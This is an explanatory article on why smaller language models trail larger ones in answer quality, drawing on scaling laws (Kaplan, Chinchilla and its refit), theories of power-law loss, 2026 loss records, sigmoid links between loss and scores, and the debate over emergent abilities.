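# Why smaller language models lag larger ones in response quality: evidence from scaling studies and benchmarks

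## Model size and the ways of measuring a quality gap

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies usually release models in several sizes at once, and the bigger models in a release tend to give better answers. It is harder to say how much better, because the same two models can score ten points apart on one maths test and one point apart on another, and both results can be accurate. Some of the disagreement about small models is about the models themselves, but a fair amount arises because people mean different things by size, quality and gap.

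A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output for a given input. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able" (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026).

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run large amounts of text through it and adjust its parameters to predict the next token better. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then trains it to answer questions, using example answers, ratings from people, and rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.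 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, and a shrinking share to size alone.

Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of size for mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token, while a mixture-of-experts model has blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters in total but only 22 billion active ones per token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion in total and 35 billion active, and by November 2026 *Universal scaling law* (2026) was analysing another Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion in total and 80 billion active. Probably neither number is the right measure of size. Qwen Team reports that its mixture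 models perform about as well as its dense models with five times as many active parameters. By that ratio, a mixture with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters performs like a dense model of about 15 billion.

### Small compared with what

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from "Small," with 124 million parameters, to "XL," with 1.5 billion (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). A model the size of XL would now be considered small almost anywhere.

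Researchers don't agree on how large a "small" language model can be. *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025) covers "small and mid-sized" models from 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), on putting a model inside a phone app, draws the line at about 3 billion, while *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) covers 0.27 to 4 billion. The small models in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) have between 70 and 410 million. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) has a model named "small" with 91.6 million parameters, next to a "micro" with 13.9 million. The largest model in the 2025 paper's range has about 150 times as many parameters as that "small" model.

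In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper in favour of small models, Nvidia researchers define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be useful to one person. They say this covered most models under 10 billion parameters in 2025, but they avoid a fixed count because hardware would soon make it obsolete. Their definition helps someone choosing what to install, but it doesn't help much in comparing two models that both fit on a laptop. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, treat "small" as relative, so BERT, with 110 million parameters, is small next to an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small next to GPT-4. The relative sense is more useful for questions about quality gaps, provided the parameter counts are given.

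### What makes one answer better than another

The most familiar measure is correctness. A benchmark, a standard test with known answers, gives the percentage of questions that a model gets right. But a correct answer can still leave out half of what the user wanted, and a model may later fail a question it once got right. Testers measure completeness by checking the output against a list of what it should contain, and reliability by running the same task many times. A program can often check whether a model followed the request, such as whether the reply is under 100 words or in the right format. Testers measure preference by showing readers two answers and asking which they like better.

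A response can have the right content and still be unusable, and this seems most visible in small models. The app in *Less Is More* needed short hints for a word game, delivered as JSON, a rigid text format that other software can parse. Given the same prompt as a large model, a small one might wrap the JSON in extra formatting marks, translate the field names into another language, stop partway through, or return valid JSON with the wrong contents. Only the last would count as a wrong answer on an exam, but any of them can break the app.

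The choice of measure can also make failed runs look successful. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters tasks that required saving a file to disk. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, yet 85 of these still exited normally. A scorer that checked only for a normal exit would have counted those 85 runs as successes.

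### Three kinds of evidence

Controlled suites give the cleanest evidence that size itself matters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. When the 12-billion model beats the 70-million one, size is almost the only possible explanation, although the bigger models were also trained with a lower learning rate (the size of each training adjustment).

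Giving models of different sizes "the same training" can mean giving them the same number of tokens or the same number of tokens per parameter. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the gap between two Pythia models comes from parameters alone. In DataDecide, a suite of ten sizes and 25 datasets that *Universal scaling law* reanalyses, each model got 100 tokens per parameter. A model ten times bigger was therefore also trained on ten times as much text, and the gap between two DataDecide models comes from both parameters and data. The amount of text matters a great deal. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, part of an open suite from 2026 that reaches 25 billion parameters, was trained on only 7 billion tokens, while Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is nearly the same size, was trained on more than forty times as many. Marin Community notes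 that accuracy on standard tests stays near chance for runs with as little computation as its 7-billion-token run.

Controlled suites are limited because almost nobody uses the models in them. These models are mostly base models without post-training, and the small ones get much less training than a company would give them. Qwen3's smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on over 30 trillion tokens, or at least 50,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 in DataDecide. A suite with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters therefore probably shows a wider quality gap between small and large models than products do.

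**Released families** are sets of models that one developer offers in several sizes, and comparing them shows what users get at each size. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the developer wants every model in the family to be good and treats the sizes differently to achieve that. The main example is distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Qwen Team distilled its smaller Qwen3 models and found that this beat reinforcement learning (training by reward) on both performance and efficiency. Part of a small Qwen3 model's score therefore comes from a larger model, and the gap within the family is smaller than it would be if the models differed only in size. USCC adds that a student usually remains weaker than its teacher, so distillation doesn't normally reverse the order.

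The published files for models in one family can differ in more than size. Wang and Huang used three Qwen3.5 models, the two smallest stored at about 8 bits per parameter and the largest at about 4. This compression, called quantization, saves memory but loses some accuracy, and here it affected only the largest model. Across families, parameter count is much less useful for predicting quality. In an earlier test by Wang and Huang, a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters outscored another developer's mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion (about 3 billion of them active) across the same eighteen tasks.

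Release date also confounds comparisons of model size. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3's dense base models perform about as well as models roughly twice their size from the previous generation, Qwen2.5. Qwen3 was pretrained on twice as many tokens, with a revised recipe. Comparing a new small model with an old large one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of progress between generations, in unknown proportions.

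**Regressions** take many released models, usually unrelated ones, and fit a line through their scores against their size. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of parameter count accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on factual knowledge stored in the model, but only about half of the variation in linguistic competence. The knowledge line is also about twice as steep. Regressions can show that some abilities track size much more closely than others, which a comparison of two models could hardly do. But the result is a correlation among models that differ in nearly everything, including age and training data, and the 81% would probably change with a different spread of sizes. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes a study of Dutch in which the models varied in size, design and training text, so no one could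 isolate the effect of size. The remedy there was a controlled suite, with five sizes trained on one Chinese corpus.

None of this works well for closed models, whose parameters can't be downloaded. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. One group of indicators covers basic properties, including model size and any other models the developer built on, such as a distillation teacher. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in that group, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

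A product name is no substitute for a published parameter count. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and OpenAI's o3-mini are both called "mini", but Microsoft published its model's parameter count (3.8 billion) and OpenAI did not. Price is also a poor substitute, since it reflects hardware, competition and the company's desired margin as well as size. Comparing a cheap closed model with an expensive one is a fair comparison of two products, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

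### Four ways to state one gap

Suppose a small model scores 80% on a test and a large one scores 90%. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the small model makes twice as many errors, 20 per 100 questions compared with 10. The gap in points shows how many more correct answers the larger model gives, while the error ratio matters more to someone who has to find and repair every mistake. The two measures differ sharply near the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% adds one point but halves the errors.

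The same pattern appears in real scores. The table compares the Qwen Team's scores for two Qwen3 base models, a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion.

| Test | 32B score | 235B score | Gap in points | Errors of 32B ÷ errors of 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6% | 71.8% | 10.2 | 1.36 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam in many subjects) | 83.6% | 87.8% | 4.2 | 1.34 |
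| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.4% | 94.4% | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.5% | 47.5% | −2.0 | 0.96 |

The MATH gap is more than twice the MMLU gap in points, but the two are practically the same in error ratios. The smaller model scores higher on GPQA, but the scores match 98 and 94 correct answers out of 198, the length of the commonly used "Diamond" version, and a four-question difference is weak evidence that the smaller model is better. The labels "small" and "large" are also awkward here, because the "small" model uses 32 billion parameters per token and the "large" one uses 22 billion.

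A third way to measure a quality gap is to ask how many parameters it would take to close it. In the older Qwen2.5 generation, the 32-billion model scored 57.7% on MATH and the 72-billion model 62.1%, so a gain of 4.4 points took 2.25 times as many parameters. Capability density, a measure some researchers use, expresses this kind of comparison as a single ratio. Measuring the gap in parameters works poorly where scores barely rise with size, because a trivial difference in points then translates into an enormous difference in parameters.

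The gap can also be measured as a delay, the time until a small model reaches the score that a large one has today. Qwen3 came out about seven months after Qwen2.5, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% on MATH, almost the same as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Advocates of small models tend to like these last two measures, which sound more favorable than a list of points lost. The Nvidia position paper credits SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, with matching 14-billion-parameter models of its own time and 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier.

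But the delay on one test is a poor guide to the delay on another. On MMLU, which depends much more on stored knowledge than MATH does, the new 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.6%, compared with 83.3% for its predecessor of the same size and 86.1% for the old 72-billion-parameter model. The gap on MMLU shrank by about a tenth in the same seven months that the gap in maths nearly closed.

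## How prediction error falls as models grow

Pretraining directly improves only how well a model predicts the next token, though test scores in maths and stored knowledge improve at different speeds. Prediction error falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can describe it with a formula, called a scaling law, and estimate how far a small model's predictions will lag behind a larger one's.

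Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token, and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every token in a long text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 10% would have a loss of 2.30. A loss of 2.0 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 13.5%. No model can reach zero, because "I really like" could also have continued with "cheese".

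### The laws of 2020 and 2022

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When there was plenty of text, the loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16%. The shape of the network had little effect, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. The gains carried over to books and Wikipedia, where the loss differed from the loss on the training text by a roughly constant amount.

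This law implies that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as big but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did build bigger models without adding much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recommended instead that parameters and training text grow in equal proportion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through a run made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of Kaplan's models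 were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU. So a larger model's advantage depends on having enough training text.

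### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss L of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because language isn't fully predictable. A/N^a is the size term, the extra loss that a model with N parameters has even after perfect training. B/D^b is the data term, the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

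The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The original constants fitted these runs badly and implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The reported uncertainty was also so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

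This happened because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made their fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the problem worse by inflating the data term by about 13% at typical amounts of text.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
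| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on how to divide computation between parameters and text. The exact ratio is less certain, and for the largest training budgets Besiroglu and colleagues could only place it between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

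### One, ten and a hundred billion parameters

Suppose a developer trains three models on the same 10 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.037 | 2.211 | 11.0% |
| 10 billion | 1.817 | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 | 13.3% |
| 100 billion | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 1.926 | 14.6% |

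An ideal predictor would be at 16.2%. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197, or 9%. Going from 10 to 100 billion adds ten times as many parameters but lowers the loss by only 0.088, or 4%. Each tenfold increase removes about 55% of the remaining size term. The 2020 law, which has no floor, would give a 16% reduction in loss at both steps.

The gap between the smallest and the largest model is 0.285, which means that the largest model gives the correct token, on average, a probability about a third higher. This difference compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens the largest model gives the actual text roughly two trillion times the probability that the smallest does.

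The average also doesn't show where the difference falls. Much of any text is easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and a small model probably does about as well on it as a large one. If the two models predicted nine tokens out of ten equally well, the whole gap would fall on the tenth, where the large model would give the correct token about 17 times the probability that the small model does. Real gaps are surely less tidy, but a small average difference can still include large differences on the few tokens that are hard to predict.

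### What more data can fix

In this formula, more text shrinks only the data term, which is 0.037 at 10 trillion tokens. Even unlimited further text would therefore close only about an eighth of the 1-billion model's gap to the 100-billion model, and only if the larger model got none of it. The remaining 0.249 of the gap comes from size. Going from 10 trillion tokens to the 36 trillion that Qwen3 used would lower the 1-billion model's loss by about 0.014, and adding 12% more parameters would give the same improvement.

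The data term matters much more when there is less training text. At 300 billion tokens it is 0.132, more than twice Gopher's size term of 0.050. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000 and Chinchilla's is 1.974, because Chinchilla's size term is 0.031 higher but its data term is 0.057 lower. Developers now often train small models on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla had, so a lack of text rarely limits those models.

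With the original constants instead of the corrected ones, the gap between the 1-billion and 100-billion models is 0.284, practically the same. But the data term at 10 trillion tokens is 0.081, more than double the corrected value. The choice of constants therefore has little effect on the estimate of what a small model loses by being small, but a large effect on the estimate of how much more text would help it.

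I trust the pattern more than the exact numbers, because the example applies the formula well beyond the training runs it was based on, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

The Chinchilla formula's separation of model size from training data is also partly an assumption, because the formula adds a term for each. In the 2020 law the two interact, so extra text helps a large model more than a small one, and the gap between them widens as the text grows. *Skaling* (2026) restores that interaction while keeping the Chinchilla exponents. On one large set of training runs, its formula's errors were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting models larger than those it was fitted on, and less than half when predicting longer training. If the interaction is real, more text does even less to help a small model catch up than the Chinchilla formula implies.

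Researchers have no settled way of fitting these laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. Researchers disagree mostly about exponents and ideal ratios, but they agree that loss falls by smaller and smaller steps as models grow.

### Why loss follows a power law

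The formula describes how loss falls but doesn't explain why. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as closing an open bracket or continuing a numbered list. In this account, models learn the most frequently used skills first because those reduce the loss most, and larger models have room for more skills.

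The power law then follows from how often each skill comes up. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model has learned the n most common ones. Its loss above the floor comes from the rarer skills, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, this loss falls as 1/N^a, which is the size term. The theory therefore predicts that skill frequency and model loss both follow power laws, with exponents that differ by one.

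Michaud and colleagues first tested this theory on artificial puzzles whose frequencies they had set. Networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. The researchers then turned to the Pythia models and grouped tokens by which parameter changes would improve the model's prediction of them. The groups often looked like recognisable skills, and their sizes roughly followed a power law with about the steepness the theory predicts. The finding is tentative, as they acknowledge, because the sizes of the groups depend on how the grouping is done.

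The other main explanation is that smaller models have less room to represent the features of language. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Language has far more features worth tracking than the list has positions, so the model stores features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When it reads one feature, it also picks up some noise from the others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore argue that this interference accounts for much of the loss. The average squared overlap between randomly chosen directions is one divided by the width, so the loss should fall in inverse proportion to width.

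This prediction fits the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 surprisingly well. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters, N, as about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. If developers add layers in proportion to width, N grows with the cube of the width, so a loss that falls as one over width falls as N to the power −1/3.

Liu, Liu and Gore tested the idea in a toy network in which they could control how much the features overlapped. With strong overlap, the loss fell in inverse proportion to width for many different distributions of feature frequency. With weak overlap, the network left out the rarer features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. They also found strong overlap in openly available language models from several families, whose loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

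In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a simple model that predicts each word from the previous word alone, using fixed random representations of limited width. The limited width was enough to produce the familiar form of scaling law, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on random walks through artificial networks of points and found scaling laws even when the data contained no power-law correlations. This counts against theories in which the power law must come from the data. But when they trained on increasingly simplified versions of natural language, the exponents changed steadily, so the data does seem to affect how fast loss falls.

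In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent of the data term from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. With no adjustable constants, the predictions matched models the researchers trained from scratch on two text collections. The theory explains the benefit of more text but not of more parameters.

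The two explanations of why size matters predict different weaknesses in small models. If models learn skills in order of frequency, a small model should be nearly as good as a large one on common material and lack rare material completely. If interference is the main cause, a small model should be somewhat less precise everywhere. Both explanations can be true, and the toy network with adjustable overlap showed both patterns. Small models do worst on rare facts, which are an obvious place to look for the difference.

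### The loss records of 2026

Until recently, nearly all the public evidence on loss came from research models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported measurements of OpenAI's own base models. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposes that AI developers use loss as a common measure, arguing that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

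According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. They can't be compared with the values near 2 in the worked example, because OpenAI measured them on its own code, a different and probably much more predictable kind of text.

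Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In December, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss on that curve also falls over time.

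These records plot loss against date, so they do not separate the effect of model size from that of better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would at least show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. The closest thing to a size comparison is GPT-4.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. GPT-5.5 later had a similar loss to GPT-4.5.

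A rough calculation suggests that size alone didn't cause the acceleration. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.05 when a developer uses that computation efficiently. Reducing a loss of about 0.9 by 0.156 in a year would then take about 45 times as much computation. The exponent comes from web text and much smaller models, so the figure could be far off, but it is a lot of growth for one year.

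Methods would also have had to improve unusually fast to be the only explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget, enough for a model of perhaps 300 million parameters, newer text helped as much as 12 times the computation would have, and newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years. They had to judge the models by benchmark scores, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. Such experiments can separate the effects of methods and computation, but nobody has published one at the scale of OpenAI's models.

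The most plausible explanation is a mixture of causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, applied the research it had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw treats this as the leading explanation, and it fits the timing, though it relies on outside estimates of how long training runs take.

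Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can shift the average loss per token. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Some critics add that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they predicted other text no better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 openly downloadable models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on web text, code and miscellaneous writing. The results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which somewhat eases the concern about code.

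Ivanov also found that pretraining loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But among models with the same loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, which he attributes mainly to better post-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

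## How a difference in prediction error becomes a difference in test scores

Even among models with the same post-training, or with none, the same difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in score on one test and no difference on another. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a test score can stay flat through several sizes, rise forty points at the next, and then barely change.

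### The S-shaped link

A model that knows nothing about a four-option question still gets it right 25% of the time by guessing, which sets a floor. The ceiling is 100%, or slightly less if the test has some ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. Between the two, the score rises as loss falls, and researchers usually describe the rise with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

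Here L is the loss, m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is in the middle. Harder tests have a lower m, because a model has to predict text better before it scores much above the floor.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, fitted a curve of this kind to the loss on each test's own answers, including the reasoning steps, instead of the loss on general text. Most of the small models they trained, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, did no better than guessing, so they had to add better-trained models to see the rest of the curve. A curve fitted to models with under 4 billion parameters gave good predictions of the scores of two models with tens of billions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a separate sigmoid for each benchmark.

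The corrected Chinchilla formula gives losses of 2.211, 2.014 and 1.926 for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Suppose these models take three four-option tests that differ only in difficulty, with halfway points at losses of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7. All three tests have a ceiling of 95% and a k of 15. These test values are invented for illustration.

| Parameters | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
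|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 94% | 36% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 95% | 80% | 26% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 90% | 27% |

The losses are the same in every column, but only the medium test shows a large gap. A developer who looked only at the easy test would see no reason to pay for the largest model. On the hard test, a hundredfold increase in size raises the score by two points, which a test with a few hundred questions couldn't reliably detect.

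The same thing happens over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a sigmoid fitted to MMLU scores to compare the leading developers with those that have much less computing power. Their models score about the same at first, then a large gap opens and eventually closes. If a job requires getting several tasks right, the leaders keep their advantage longer.

Loss seems to matter more for test scores than size itself. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start as loss fell. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and GSM8K in both languages)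 stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

This fits Chinchilla's win over the larger Gopher. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Suppose a single mistake in a task spoils the result, and a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large model 99% of the time. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a model with accuracy p per step finishes n steps without error with probability p^n.

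| Steps | Small model (95% per step) | Large model (99% per step) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 54 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 36 |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

If a large model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a small model 95%, the 4-point gap on one step becomes 46 points over 20 steps, assuming that errors are independent and every step must be right. The gap is widest at about 40 steps and then shrinks, because both models nearly always fail very long tasks. The small model makes five times as many mistakes per step, and that ratio is a better guide to performance on long tasks than the 4-point gap.

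Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the probability of n correct steps is e^(−n × loss). The logarithm of the score is therefore proportional to the loss, and it should follow a power law if the loss does. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports this pattern in benchmark scores when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed.

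Real mistakes aren't independent. If the small model made all its mistakes on the hardest 5% of tasks, it would finish the other 95% without error, however many steps they had. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes would also do better than p^n. So the table is a poor forecast for any particular pair of models, and the gap over 20 steps will often be smaller than 46 points.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

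Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend among the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples:

- GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, where its score jumped. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.
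- On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.
- In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and PaLM, another Google model, beat chance only at 540 billion.

Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower these sizes, and it did. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA, a later model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

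Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jumps. They found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of 39 scoring methods. One is exact match, which marks the whole answer wrong if any token is wrong, as in the 20-step example. The other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 35%, raising the correct option from 10% to 34% earns nothing, while a further rise to 36% earns the full point.

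"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It uses four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by exact match, accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. A 100-question test usually can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero.

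This explains a lot, but the jump still matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one that is a single digit off, so for that person only the large model works. The dispute is mostly about whether the change inside the models is sudden and whether anyone could have predicted it.

Wei and colleagues had already considered partial credit and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. They had also measured loss on six tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would jump. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei again gives this unpredictability as a reason emergence matters.

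Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The probability that models gave the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but only to the 0.75 that a model that knows nothing can reach on a four-option test by giving every option 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear, so some of the smoothness they found may come from models learning to guess more evenly.

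The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, where it finds that the jumps remain when the metric is changed. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is 70 points.

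*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes a different explanation to Lu and colleagues. They argue that the supposed new abilities combine memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This would make emergence less mysterious, but larger models would still be the ones that can do the tasks.

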